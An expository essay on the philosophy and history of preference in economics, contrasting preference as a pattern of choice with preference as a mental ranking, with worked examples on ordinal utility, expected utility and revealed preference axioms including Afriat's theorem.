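# Preference as a Disposition to Choose and Preference as an Evaluative Ranking

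## Two meanings of "she prefers A to B"

A preference is a comparison of options as better, worse or equal for some agent. Economists build most of their models of consumers on preferences, decision theorists use them to state conditions for rational choice, and some moral philosophers hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers. They share a good deal of mathematics but disagree about what a preference is. Some take it to be a pattern in what a person chooses or would choose, and others a ranking in her mind that guides her choices and helps to explain them.

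The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen illustrated the difference with a case that Dietrich and List (2016) retell in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. A host offers a dinner guest a large, a medium-sized and a small apple. At home the guest would take a larger apple over a smaller one, but here she takes the medium one to be polite.

Suppose a woman takes a medium apple instead of a large one, and someone across the table says she prefers the medium one. If the remark means only that she picked the medium apple, it is true. It could also mean that she would pick it, but that depends on the setting, since she would take the medium apple at this table and the large one in her own kitchen. Or it could be about how she ranks the two. She might rank the large apple higher for eating but, taking manners into account, rank taking the medium one above taking the large one.

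Ordinary English does not distinguish these two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) lists comparative evaluation, favouring, and a ranking for purposes of choice among the everyday meanings of "preference". All of them involve a comparison between at least two things, which is why "she prefers apples" is incomplete in a way that "she wants an apple" is not.

### The relation and its numbers

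The formal theory starts from a preference relation, usually weak preference, which is written ≽ and read as "at least as good as". Let L, M and S be the apples. For the guest at home, L ≽ M means that the large apple is, for her, at least as good as the medium one. Two further relations follow from weak preference. She strictly prefers L to M, written L ≻ M, when L ≽ M holds and M ≽ L does not. She is indifferent between them, written L ∼ M, when both hold.

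Theorists usually add two conditions:

- Completeness: for any options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Three apples make three pairs. Completeness requires that in each pair one apple is better, the other is better, or they tie, which allows 27 patterns. Transitivity rules out 14 of these, including cycles such as L ≻ M ≻ S ≻ L and patterns with some ties, such as L ∼ M and M ∼ S with L ≻ S. The remaining 13 are all the ways of ranking three apples if ties are allowed.

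Real people can fail both conditions. Someone who knows that she likes L best has no need to rank M and S, though she probably could after a little reflection. She may be unable to rank other pairs however long she thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

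The standard problem case for transitivity is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between any two neighbouring cups may be indifferent between them. Yet she clearly prefers the first cup, with no sugar, to the last, with 999 grains.

Theorists defend transitivity by arguing that someone with cyclic preferences can be led to lose money. Imagine a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can start again. The argument assumes that she will always pay something for the next swap, whatever she has already paid. Even if she will, the argument shows only that cyclic preferences are expensive,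 not that nobody has them. The philosopher Donald Davidson made a stronger claim, that transitivity is part of the meaning of "preferred to", as it is of "longer than".

A utility function u can represent any complete and transitive relation over a finite set of options. It assigns each option a number so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. One such function gives each option the number of options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If L ≻ M ≻ S, the large apple gets 3, the medium 2 and the small 1. If L and M tie above S, the numbers are 3, 3 and 1.

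The recipe works because the ranking is transitive and complete. By transitivity, the higher-ranked apple is at least as good as everything the lower-ranked one is at least as good as, so the higher one's number cannot be smaller. If the higher one is strictly better, its number is larger, because its count includes itself (by completeness) and the lower one's count does not include it. For infinite sets of options, these two conditions are not enough, and theorists have to add technical ones.

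Only the order of the numbers matters here. The values 100, 7 and −2 represent L ≻ M ≻ S as well as 3, 2 and 1 do, so it makes no sense to ask whether the guest likes the large apple twice as much as the medium one. A utility function of this kind contains no information beyond the preference relation, and despite its name, it does not measure pleasure.

When the dinner guest is offered only the medium and small apples, she takes the small one, again to be polite. If she always takes the apple she ranks strictly highest, her first choice puts M above S and her second puts S above M. No ranking of the three apples fits both choices. A ranking becomes possible if the theorist describes the options more fully, treating a medium apple taken while a larger one remains for somebody else as a different option from a medium apple that is the largest in the bowl. The formal theory does not specify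 how finely to describe the options, so whoever applies it has to decide.

### What the conditions leave open

These definitions don't refer to choosing, wanting or judging. "At least as good as" is only a conventional way of reading the symbol ≽. If it is read as "at least as heavy as" instead, the relation is still complete and transitive for the three apples, and weight in grams is a utility function for it. Logicians also apply the same formulas to what is objectively better, regardless of what anyone wants. A preference has to be something that could at least roughly satisfy these conditions, but many kinds of thing could.

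Dietrich and List distinguish two senses of "theory" that apply to scientific theories in general. A theory in the bare sense is a set of sentences. An interpreted theory adds the models, or possible ways for the world to be, that its users take the sentences to be about. Two economists can therefore write down the same conditions on ≽ and prove the same theorems but hold different interpreted theories.

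In the simplest cases, their disagreement makes no difference to the data. If an agent faces no uncertainty and all her choices are consistent in the standard ways, exactly one ordering of the options fits them, so anyone who knows the full pattern of her choices can work out the ordering, and vice versa. Dietrich and List accept that in such a case one might regard what the ordering is, beyond the choices, as a mainly metaphysical question. They think it has practical consequences in cases that don't meet these conditions, like the dinner guest's.

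### The choice reading and the evaluative reading

On the choice reading, a preference is just a pattern of actual or hypothetical choice. The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends this reading for decision theory in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021). Roughly, she holds that someone who prefers one outcome to another "actually does, or hypothetically would choose" the first when both are on offer, and that the preference is nothing more than this. Without the word "hypothetically", nobody could have a preference between two things that she had never had the chance to choose between.

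Philosophers often call this view behaviourism about preference, but it is less sweeping than the name suggests. Its defenders can accept that people have minds, and even that they have likings and rankings in the everyday sense. Beck (2024), a critic of the view, illustrates this in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* with an economist in a restaurant. She can tell the waiter that she prefers red wine to white and mean that she values the red more. At work, she can consistently use "preference" as a technical term for a pattern of choices, as long as she remembers which use is which.

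On the evaluative reading, a preference is a mental ranking of options that guides choice. Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the broader position that preferences in economics are mental states of some kind. On their view, an agent's behaviour is evidence for "something other than behaviour, namely the agent's mental states", and those states cause the behaviour. Mentalists disagree about whether the relevant state is liking one thing more, desiring it more strongly, or judging it better all things considered. The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives the most detailed version, in which a preference is a ranking of options by everything the agent finds relevant to the choice.

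This kind of ranking need not be selfish. In 1977, Sen identified two meanings of "preference" in economics, one being choice and the other a ranking by expected advantage to the person herself. Hausman rejects both as definitions. *Taking Preferences Seriously*, Decancq's review of Hausman's book, reports Hausman's argument that very few people confuse "What do I prefer?" with "What is best for me?". The dinner guest can think the large apple would be best for her and still rank taking the medium one higher.

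On either reading, it can be true that she prefers taking the medium apple at this table, with all three apples on offer. The readings differ on what makes it true. On the choice reading, it is enough that she takes the apple or would take it, whether from courtesy, habit or fear of the host. On the evaluative reading, she must have a ranking in her mind that puts this option first, and that ranking causes her to reach for the apple. If she took the apple without comparing anything, she would still have the preference on the choice reading, but a defender of the evaluative reading would have to ask whether she had a ranking she did not stop to consult or had no ranking.

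### Three senses of "revealed preference theory"

Much of the argument between the two sides is about "revealed preference theory", a name people use for different things. Beck distinguishes three of them.

One is a research programme that began in 1938, when the economist Paul Samuelson set out to derive the theory of consumer demand from conditions on observable choices, without mentioning utility. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that, with stronger conditions on choice, the new theory had the same implications for demand as the old theory of preferences. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of observed choices. As Beck remarks, the programme aimed to get rid of utility but ended up producing tools for deriving utility functions.

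Beck illustrates how economists use those tools today with a description by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. In it, an economist has observed choices from some sets of options but not from others. She writes down a family of utility functions with adjustable parameters, estimates the parameters from the observed choices, and predicts the unobserved choices by finding the option to which the estimated function assigns the highest number.

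Another sense is the thesis that economists should consider only data about people's choices as evidence. This excludes what people say in surveys, and it excludes psychological experiments and brain scans except where they record choices. The last sense is the thesis that the preference relations in economics are only concise descriptions of patterns in choice, which is the choice reading again. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued in 2008 for what they called "mindless economics", are the usual example of people who combine the restriction on evidence with the choice reading.

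Someone can accept the research programme and reject the thesis about what preferences are, because the programme's central results are conditional. If a person's choices satisfy certain conditions, then some utility function fits them. An economist can prove this, estimate a function from supermarket receipts and predict next month's shopping, while believing that the function describes a ranking in the shoppers' heads. Her belief is consistent with the theorem, which establishes that the function exists but not what it represents.

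She could even accept the restriction on evidence. Dietrich and List draw a comparison with archaeology, where the evidence is pots, pans and other broken objects, but the theories are about how people lived. They add that the word "revealed" suggests that choices are evidence of something else.

Where one of the three supports another, Beck describes the support as running the other way. People often cite the claim that preferences are patterns of choice as a reason for admitting only choice data, and that restriction in turn favours the research programme's tools. Defenders of the choice reading also distinguish the three. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, argues separately that some appeal to agents' beliefs is compatible with standard revealed preference methods and that it is compatible with a behavioural interpretation of preference.

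It is unclear how many economists hold the choice reading. Thoma calls it very popular in economics, and Beck says that many economists endorse it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed Samuelson in defining preference by choice, and a psychological interpretation now appears to dominate. Part of this conflict may come from the ambiguity Beck describes, because an economist's use of revealed preference tools is easy to observe but does not settle what she thinks a preference is.

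The question matters for machines trained on human choices because training often involves the step that Bernheim and Rangel describe, using numbers fitted to people's past choices to predict choices that nobody has made yet. If the numbers only summarise choices, they only need to predict choices correctly, but if they are supposed to represent people's rankings, a machine might predict well and still have the rankings wrong. Whether a ranking captures what a person values is a separate question.

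## How economists replaced measurable pleasure with a ranking

The word "utility" comes from economists who used it for something people feel. In 1866, William Stanley Jevons, one of the founders of mathematical economics in Britain, described a feeling as a curve, with time along the bottom and intensity up the side. The area under the curve was the quantity of feeling, and goods had utility because they increased pleasure or reduced pain. Five years later, in *The Theory of Political Economy*, he presented the whole of economics as "a Calculus of Pleasure and Pain".

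A calculus of this kind seems to need a unit, and Jevons admitted that a unit of pleasure is hard even to conceive. He inferred pleasure from its effects instead. Physicists measure gravity by the swing of a pendulum, and Jevons wrote that "the will is our pendulum", whose swings are recorded in market price lists. If a woman stops buying sugar at a certain price, a little more sugar would give her about as much pleasure as the money it costs. Jevons thought his theory seldom needed more than such comparisons between nearly equal pleasures.

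He also quoted the philosopher Alexander Bain, who held that the greater of two pleasures sways the action, and that the action alone determines which pleasure is greater. On this view, nobody could observe a person choosing the lesser pleasure, or learn from a single choice how much greater the chosen pleasure was.

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Edgeworth proposed a unit for measuring pleasure: the smallest increase a person can notice. If a tea drinker can notice twelve such increases in her first cup and six in her second, then on this measure the first cup gives her twice the pleasure. *Edgeworth versus Fisher on utility measurement*, by Chaigneau, traces the method to Gustav Fechner, a German pioneer in measuring sensation. The method assumes that all noticeable increases are equal. Edgeworth called their equality "a first principle incapable of proof", and he conceded that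 "atoms of pleasure are not easy to distinguish and discern".

He persisted because he wanted to add up pleasure across people. He compared distributing wealth to dividing fuel among engines of different efficiency. If some people get more happiness than others from the same means, equal shares may not produce the greatest total happiness. To find out whether they do, someone has to know how much happiness each person gets.

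Textbooks often call this generation "cardinalists", meaning that they treated the differences between utility numbers, and not only their order, as informative. Moscati (2011), in *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists?*, argues that the label fits them badly. They wanted to measure pleasure, which for them meant finding its ratio to a unit, as when a carpenter finds that a table is twice as long as his rod. Ranking differences is less demanding because it needs no unit. A tea drinker, for example, might judge that her second cup added more pleasure than her third.

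### Why demand depends only on the order

The American economist Irving Fisher attacked Edgeworth's unit in his doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Investigations in the Theory of Value and Prices* (1892). He remarked that a physicist would be wrong to define the unit of force as the smallest muscular sensation a person can feel. He called the "foisting of Psychology on Economics" inappropriate and vicious. He replaced pleasure with desire. By his definition, two pounds of sugar and ten yards of calico have equal utility for someone who does not desire either one to the exclusion of the other.

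Fisher also saw that a theory of market equilibrium needs only what he called directions of indifference, the small exchanges of one good for another that leave a person no better and no worse off. Starting around 1900, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto rebuilt the theory on this basis. Edgeworth had derived indifference curves, each joining bundles of goods that a person ranks equally, from a known quantity of utility, whereas Pareto began with the curves and treated utility as an index attached to them. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, put his proof into words and worked out how much of the older theory had to change.

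To illustrate the proof, suppose a shopper buys only rice and beans, and the function u = xy represents her ranking, where x is kilos of rice and y is kilos of beans. Three baskets each hold one kilo of beans, with one, two and three kilos of rice. Their utilities are 1, 2 and 3. Squaring every utility gives these baskets 1, 4 and 9. The basket with the highest number among those she can afford is still the same.

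The same holds when she can choose any amounts within her budget. If she has 12 dollars, and rice costs 2 dollars a kilo and beans 1 dollar, her best basket is 3 kilos of rice and 6 of beans, with a utility of 18. If she buys one kilo less or more of rice and spends the rest on beans, she gets 2 and 8 or 4 and 4, and the utility is 16 in both cases. Squaring gives 324 for the best basket and 256 for the other two, so she still buys 3 and 6. Squaring also leaves her demand unchanged at every other price and income.

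Claims about how much more satisfaction one basket gives than another do change with the numbers chosen. If the small, middle and large baskets are assigned 1, 2 and 3, the two steps between them are equal. If they are assigned 1, 4 and 9, the first step is 3 and the second is 5. Even the old law that each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before depends on the numbers. Each extra kilo of rice adds the same amount on the first scale, a growing amount on the second, and a shrinking amount on a third scale that uses square roots (1, 1.41, 1.73).

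Squaring non-negative numbers is one example of an order-preserving transformation, a rule that gives a higher number to whatever had a higher number before. Hicks and Allen concluded that any increasing series would do equally well "so far as the actual behaviour of any individual can possibly show". The shopper may still feel a larger improvement at one step than at the other, even if her purchases give no clue to it.

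### The marginal rate of substitution

If total utility has no definite size, neither does marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more of a good. Hicks and Allen replaced marginal utility with the marginal rate of substitution. The rate of beans for rice is the quantity of beans, per kilo of rice lost, that would leave a person neither better nor worse off after a very small loss of rice.

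In the older language, the marginal rate of substitution is the marginal utility of rice divided by that of beans. For u = xy, an extra bit of rice adds utility at the rate y and an extra bit of beans at the rate x, so the ratio is y/x. For the squared function x²y², the marginal utilities change to 2xy² and 2x²y, but their ratio is still y/x.

The reason is general. If v = f(u), and f is smooth with a positive slope, then by the chain rule

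∂v/∂x = f′(u) · ∂u/∂x and ∂v/∂y = f′(u) · ∂u/∂y.

The factor f′(u) appears in both marginal utilities and cancels when one is divided by the other. In a diagram, the marginal rate of substitution is the slope of the indifference curve, ignoring the minus sign, and relabelling the curves does not change their slope. Hicks and Allen preferred the name "marginal rate of substitution" to "ratio of marginal utilities" because they thought that the two marginal utilities, once mentioned, have "an almost irresistible tendency to wander apart".

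The rate also explains the shopper's purchase. At the shop's prices, she can buy two more kilos of beans for each kilo of rice she gives up. If one kilo of beans were enough to compensate her for a kilo of rice, she would gain by switching towards beans. She has no reason to switch in either direction only when her rate equals the price ratio of 2, and at 3 kilos of rice and 6 of beans her rate is 6/3, or 2.

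Diminishing marginal utility needed a replacement as well. Suppose she has 4 kilos of rice and 3 of beans, and loses the rice a kilo at a time. To stay on the curve xy = 12, she needs one more kilo of beans for the first kilo of rice, two for the second and six for the third. Hicks and Allen called this an increasing marginal rate of substitution. (Textbooks now usually call it diminishing, because they describe the swap in the other direction.) The rate depends only on which baskets she ranks equally, so it is the same on every scale.

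Other concepts no longer made sense once utility represented only a ranking. Edgeworth and Pareto had called two goods complementary if more of one raises the marginal utility of the other, and competitive if it lowers it. With u = xy, more beans raise the marginal utility of rice. With log(xy), they leave it unchanged, and with −1/(xy), they lower it. All three functions represent the same ranking, so the old test can classify rice and beans as complementary, competitive or neither, depending on which function the economist chooses.

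### What the ordinalists gave up

Ordinal demand theory makes no use of the intensity of satisfaction, but it does not show that intensity does not exist or cannot be measured. Fisher, who was scornful of Edgeworth's unit, announced in 1925 that he would soon publish a statistical attempt to measure marginal utility and discuss its use in deciding how progressive an income tax should be.

Jevons had already given up comparisons between persons in 1871. He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, but that nobody could ever discover the difference if it applied equally to all feelings. Ordinalism made such comparisons harder still, because any numbers that preserve a person's ranking represent it equally well. Suppose a spare kilo of rice would move Ann from 1 to 2 or Ben from 2 to 3. The gains are equal, so adding up the numbers gives no reason to favour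 either. Squaring only Ben's numbers changes none of his choices, but it raises his gain to 5, and the total now favours giving him the rice.

Edgeworth had objected that theories of public finance relied on measurable utility. Hicks and Allen replied that economists could recover those theories later as a special case resting on "a particular ethical postulate". Comparisons between people would then come from a moral assumption rather than from evidence about them.

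Levy and Peart (2016), in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, argue that psychology left economics when economists stopped making comparisons between persons. Jevons makes a tight link between the two harder to defend, because he refused to make such comparisons but still based all of economics on "the condition of a mind". Bruni and Sugden (2007), in *The road not taken*, argue that the break came with Pareto, who made economics a separate science of rational choice. Before him, they say, neoclassical economists drew on theoretical and experimental psychology. Economists who follow Pareto have to justify the assumption that preferences are consistent and stable.

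Jevons could support his law of diminishing utility by observing that human wants are "more or less quickly satiated", but in 1934 Hicks and Allen had no such support for an increasing marginal rate of substitution. They needed it for a stable equilibrium, admitted that assuming it everywhere was "a serious assumption", and decided to keep it until significant facts contradicted it.

Yet economists could drop psychological theory and still treat preference as a ranking in the mind, as Fisher most clearly did. He wanted to avoid disputes about whether pleasure, duty or fear lies behind desire, but he thought it indisputable that desire comes before every economic act. His basic postulate was "Each individual acts as he desires", and he called it "psycho-economic". Hicks and Allen wrote of a person's "system of wants" and of what would leave him better or worse off. But they also described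 the new theory as a "general logic of choice", so it is unclear from their wording whether they meant a mental ranking or a disposition to choose.

Pareto is harder to classify. According to the chapter *Ordinal Utility* in Moscati's history of utility measurement, Pareto treated preference as the fundamental notion and utility as a numerical index of it. He also remarked that the individual may disappear from the theory once he has left a photograph of his tastes. This fits the choice reading if the photograph is just a record of choices, but a photograph normally depicts something other than itself, which suggests that the tastes are separate from the record.

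In Vienna, Franz Čuhel and Ludwig von Mises reached an ordinal view independently of Pareto. They argued that no one could find a unit of utility. This too is an objection to measuring a mental state, and one can accept it and still believe the state exists.

Guala, in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, separates two projects that are easily confused: replacing pleasure with an index of preferences, and reducing preferences to observed choices. The first succeeded and became standard economics, while the second had problems from the start. The order of events supports his distinction. When Samuelson tried to drop utility in 1938, he was also dissatisfied with the ordinal theory. As Beck describes it, he wanted to remove preferences along with utility because he regarded both as unobservable. If the ordinalists had already used "preference" to mean only choices, he would have had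 much less to remove.

### Gambles and the return of cardinal numbers

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern brought back numbers whose differences matter, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They did it by considering how a person ranks gambles as well as things. The probabilities in these gambles are known in advance, whereas the statistician Leonard Savage later derived probabilities from choices too. In a common modern statement, the theorem needs a complete and transitive ranking of gambles and two further conditions:

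- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B for certain.
- Independence: if A ≽ B, then a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as the same gamble with B in place of A, and the reverse also holds when p is above zero.

If a person's ranking meets these conditions, the outcomes can be assigned numbers so that she always ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' numbers weighted by their probabilities. If u is one such assignment, the only others that work in the same way are au + b, where a is positive. They differ only in their zero point and the size of their unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

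Squaring the utilities therefore no longer leaves the shopper's preferences unchanged. Suppose she can have either the middle basket for certain or a fair coin toss between the small and large ones. If her utilities are 1, 2 and 3, the toss has an expected utility of 2, the same as the middle basket, so she is indifferent. If they are 1, 4 and 9, the toss has an expected utility of 5 against 4 for the middle basket, so she takes the toss. With these squared utilities, she would be indifferent only if her chance of getting the large basket fell to 3/8.

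The shopper's indifference to the toss does not show that each step up gives her the same extra satisfaction, so economists had not found Jevons's missing measure. Suppose her satisfactions from the three baskets are 1, 4 and 9, and she is cautious, so she ranks gambles by the average of the square roots of satisfaction. Another shopper has satisfactions of 1, 2 and 3 and ranks gambles by average satisfaction. The two shoppers make the same choices among all gambles over these baskets, so the theorem assigns both of them utilities of 1, 2 and 3, which match only the second shopper's satisfactions.

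Someone who wants to read the numbers as strengths of feeling can call the first shopper irrational by adding the premise that a rational person would maximise her average satisfaction. That premise is contestable, since a person may reasonably care about safety as well as average satisfaction. The four conditions restrict only how a person ranks gambles, and the first shopper satisfies all of them. To tell the two women apart, an economist would need other evidence, such as what they report about their feelings. Comparing one woman's satisfaction with the other's is no easier than it was for Jevons, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by a thousand still changes none of her choices.

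## Deriving a ranking from choices

The ordinalists based their theory of demand on a ranking, which nobody can observe directly. Samuelson started from purchases instead, and his stated aim in 1938, which Beck quotes, was "eliminating the last vestiges of utility analysis" from economics. Ordinal theory restricts how a shopper's purchases can respond to prices and income, and Samuelson wanted to derive the same restrictions from a condition on the purchases themselves.

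Economists now call his condition the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys basket B when she could have afforded basket C, they say that B is directly revealed preferred to C. The weak axiom requires that two different baskets never be directly revealed preferred to each other, so whenever she buys C, B must be beyond her budget.

In symbols, let pₜ be the prices on occasion t and xₜ the basket she buys. The cost of a basket x at those prices, pₜ·x, is each quantity multiplied by its price, added up. For two different baskets, the weak axiom is:

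if pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ, then pₛ·xₛ < pₛ·xₜ.

### A test with two purchases

Suppose a shopper buys only rice and beans, and (1,2) stands for one kilo of rice and two of beans. On Monday, rice costs $1 a kilo and beans cost $2 a kilo. On Friday, the prices are reversed.

| Day | Cost of (1,2) | Cost of (2,1) | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, prices (1,2) | 5 | 4 | (1,2) |
| Friday, prices (2,1) | 4 | 5 | (2,1) |

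On Monday she could have bought (2,1) and had a dollar left for more food. If she buys the basket she ranks highest, and would always like a little more of something, she must rank (1,2) strictly above (2,1). By the same reasoning, Friday's purchase implies that she ranks (2,1) strictly above (1,2). No ranking can place each basket strictly above the other, so her purchases violate the weak axiom.

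If she had instead bought (1,3) on Friday, she would still have spent 5 dollars. She could have bought (1,2) for 4 dollars that day, so (1,3) would be revealed preferred to (1,2). Monday's purchase would not contradict this, because (1,3) cost 7 dollars on Monday and she spent only 5, so the two purchases would pass the test.

### Longer cycles and Afriat's theorem

With two goods, checking pairs of purchases in this way is enough to find every inconsistency. *Transitivity of preferences* credits Rose with the first formal statement of this fact, in 1958. With three goods, it is no longer true. Suppose the shopper has 2 dollars a week and buys one kilo of something:

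- In week 1, rice costs 2 dollars, beans 1 and lentils 3. She buys rice.
- In week 2, rice costs 3 dollars, beans 2 and lentils 1. She buys beans.
- In week 3, rice costs 1 dollar, beans 3 and lentils 2. She buys lentils.

She chose rice over beans, beans over lentils and lentils over rice. No two of these purchases contradict each other, but the three together form a cycle. Houthakker's strong axiom, from 1950, rules out cycles of any length. Write xₜ R xₛ if a chain of direct comparisons leads from xₜ to xₛ. For two different baskets, the strong axiom is:

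if xₜ R xₛ, then pₛ·xₛ < pₛ·xₜ.

Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that the economist knows a shopper's whole demand function, meaning what she would buy at every combination of prices and income. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, contrast this with Afriat's more realistic assumption in 1967 that the economist has only a finite list of her purchases.

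Afriat also relaxed the strong axiom slightly to allow for ties. If rice and beans both cost a dollar, and the shopper buys (1,2) one day and (2,1) the next, she violates the strong axiom, though she may simply like the two baskets equally. Hal Varian later named the relaxed condition the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP:

if xₜ R xₛ, then pₛ·xₛ ≤ pₛ·xₜ.

When she buys xₛ, in other words, a basket revealed preferred to it must not have been cheaper. Afriat's theorem is that, for any finite list of prices and purchases, the following are equivalent:

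- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- Some non-satiated utility function fits them, giving each purchased basket at least as high a number as every other basket she could have afforded.
- There are numbers Uₜ and λₜ, with every λₜ above zero, such that Uₛ − Uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases.
- Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits them.

"Non-satiated" means that every basket has another close to it with a higher number. Without this condition, the theorem would be useless, because a function that gave every basket the same number would fit any purchases.

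In the third condition, Uₜ represents the utility of basket xₜ, and λₜ represents the extra utility of another dollar. For the original Monday and Friday purchases, the condition requires U₂ − U₁ ≤ −λ₁ and U₁ − U₂ ≤ −λ₂. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible if both λs are positive.

With Friday's purchase changed to (1,3), the requirements become U₂ − U₁ ≤ 2λ₁ and U₁ − U₂ ≤ −λ₂. The numbers U₁ = 0, U₂ = 1 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfy both. An economist can then build a utility function by writing one linear expression for each purchase, Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ), and taking the smallest. For x kilos of rice and y of beans, the result is:

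u(x, y) = min(x + 2y − 5, 2x + y − 4).

On Monday she can spend at most 5 dollars, so x + 2y is at most 5 and no affordable basket scores above 0, the score of the basket she buys, (1,2). On Friday 2x + y is at most 5, so no affordable basket scores above 1, the score of the basket she buys, (1,3). On both days, no basket she can afford scores higher than the one she buys.

Hicks and Allen assumed that the marginal rate of substitution increases as a person gives up more of a good, and promised to keep this assumption until significant facts contradicted it. The last condition bears on the assumption because the rate never falls under a concave utility function. If any non-satiated utility function fits a finite list of purchases at fixed prices, then one under which the rate never falls also fits, so such purchases alone could never have provided the contradicting facts.

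### Choices from menus

Many choices don't involve prices or budgets. To study them, economists use a choice function C, which assigns to each menu S the options C(S) that a person would be willing to take from it. There is always at least one, and there are several if she would be equally content with any of them. Sen's two conditions compare a menu with a larger or smaller one:

- Alpha (contraction): if an option is in C(S), and the menu shrinks to T but still includes the option, then it is in C(T).
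- Beta (expansion): if two options are both in C(S), and the menu grows to T, then C(T) contains both of them or neither.

Sen illustrated alpha and beta with sport. Under alpha, if the world champion is from Pakistan, she must also be the champion of Pakistan. Under beta, if two players share the Pakistani title and one is a world champion, the other must be too. The polite guest violates alpha because she takes the medium apple from three but the small one when only the medium and small are left.

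If the menus include every finite set of options, alpha and beta both hold exactly when C always selects the top-ranked options on the menu according to some complete and transitive ranking. Her choices from pairs determine this ranking, with X ≽ Y if she would be willing to take X from a menu of X and Y. The ranking is complete because she would take something from every pair.

The relation ≽ is transitive. Suppose X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, and she is offered all three. If she would take Z, then by alpha she would also take Z from Y and Z alone. She would take Y from that pair too, because Y ≽ Z, so by beta she would take Y from the three. If she would take Y from the three, the same reasoning shows that she would take X. She would therefore take X in every case, and by alpha she would take it from X and Z alone, so X ≽ Z. Wakker (1989) cites Kenneth Arrow (1959) and Marcel Richter (1966) for the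 main results of this kind.

The theorem requires choices from all the menus. Suppose a person is observed choosing only from pairs, and she takes X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Her choices form a cycle, but neither condition can fail because none of these menus contains another. A condition fails only when she chooses from all three options, because whichever she takes, she rejected it in one of the pairs.

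### What the theorems prove

If a person's choices meet the conditions, these theorems guarantee that there is a ranking, in the mathematical sense, and that she chooses as if she were picking the highest-ranked option available. The proofs construct the ranking from her choices, so it exists whether or not she has ever compared anything.

A shopper who always spends half her money on rice and half on beans, whatever they cost, buys the same baskets as a shopper who maximises u = xy, where x and y are the quantities of rice and beans. This holds at all prices and incomes, because maximising xy always means spending half on each good. The first shopper's choices therefore pass every test of consistency, even though she divides her money without comparing baskets.

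Real people also sometimes choose consistently by following simple rules. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) warn in *Who Is (More) Rational?* that people can do this in a complicated task, in which case the "revealed" ordering may not be the true one. In an experiment by de Clippel and colleagues, cited by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, people whose choices fit utility maximisation often relied on rules of thumb that mimic it.

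Even if the shopper does rank baskets, her purchases may not show how. This function fits the two consistent purchases as well as the earlier one:

v(x, y) = min(2x + 4y − 10, 2x + y − 1).

The functions u and v rank some baskets differently. For a basket of 4 kilos of rice and 1 of beans and a basket of 4 kilos of beans and no rice, u assigns values of 1 and 0, while v assigns 2 and 3. At most one of these functions can match her ranking of the two baskets, so it would be a mistake to equate her preference with whichever function an economist fits. More purchases would narrow the possibilities, but a finite number usually leaves more than one.

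Failing the test doesn't show that someone lacks a ranking either. As Choi and colleagues point out, she may miscalculate or make a mistake in carrying out her choice, or something the economist has not observed may have changed what she wants. If the shopper in the first example developed a taste for rice between Monday and Friday, she could have had a consistent ranking on each day.

Defenders of the choice reading can accept all of this, because for them the pattern of choices is the preference and the function only summarises it. Gul and Pesendorfer wrote that in the standard approach "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, quotes this and replies that it misdescribes what economists do, since the preferences they use determine choices only together with beliefs.

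### Actual or hypothetical choices

Someone who defines preference by choice still has to say which choices count. If only actual choices do, the shopper has no preference yet between the mixed basket and the beans. Actual choices also leave ties undefined, because when she likes two baskets equally, she still takes one and appears to prefer it. Combining her Monday and Friday purchases into one ranking also requires assuming that her tastes stayed the same, since she never faces both days' prices at once.

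Hypothetical choices can fill these gaps, and in practice applying the theorem about alpha and beta requires them. Even ten options make 1,013 menus of two or more, and nobody has chosen from all of them. *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (Vredenburgh, 2023) defines a dispositional preference as a simple rule of behaviour that leads to the same choice across a particular type of context.

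If preference is defined by what the shopper would choose, the context of the choice is hard to specify. She might choose one basket when hungry and another after lunch, and "what she would choose" does not specify either situation. It is also unclear how the definition applies to things nobody could offer her, such as sunshine tomorrow instead of rain. Hypothetical choices are no easier to observe in a shop than rankings are, so the definition gives up some of the advantage Samuelson was looking for, although an economist can test some of these choices by making the offer.

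Scholars disagree about what Samuelson intended. According to Vredenburgh, Hausman thinks Samuelson is best read as defining preferences by actual choices. Cohen (1995), in *Samuelson's operationalist-descriptivist thesis*, reads him as redefining utility in terms of observable operations rather than abolishing it. By 1947 Samuelson allowed that conditions on demand and on preferences could complement each other.

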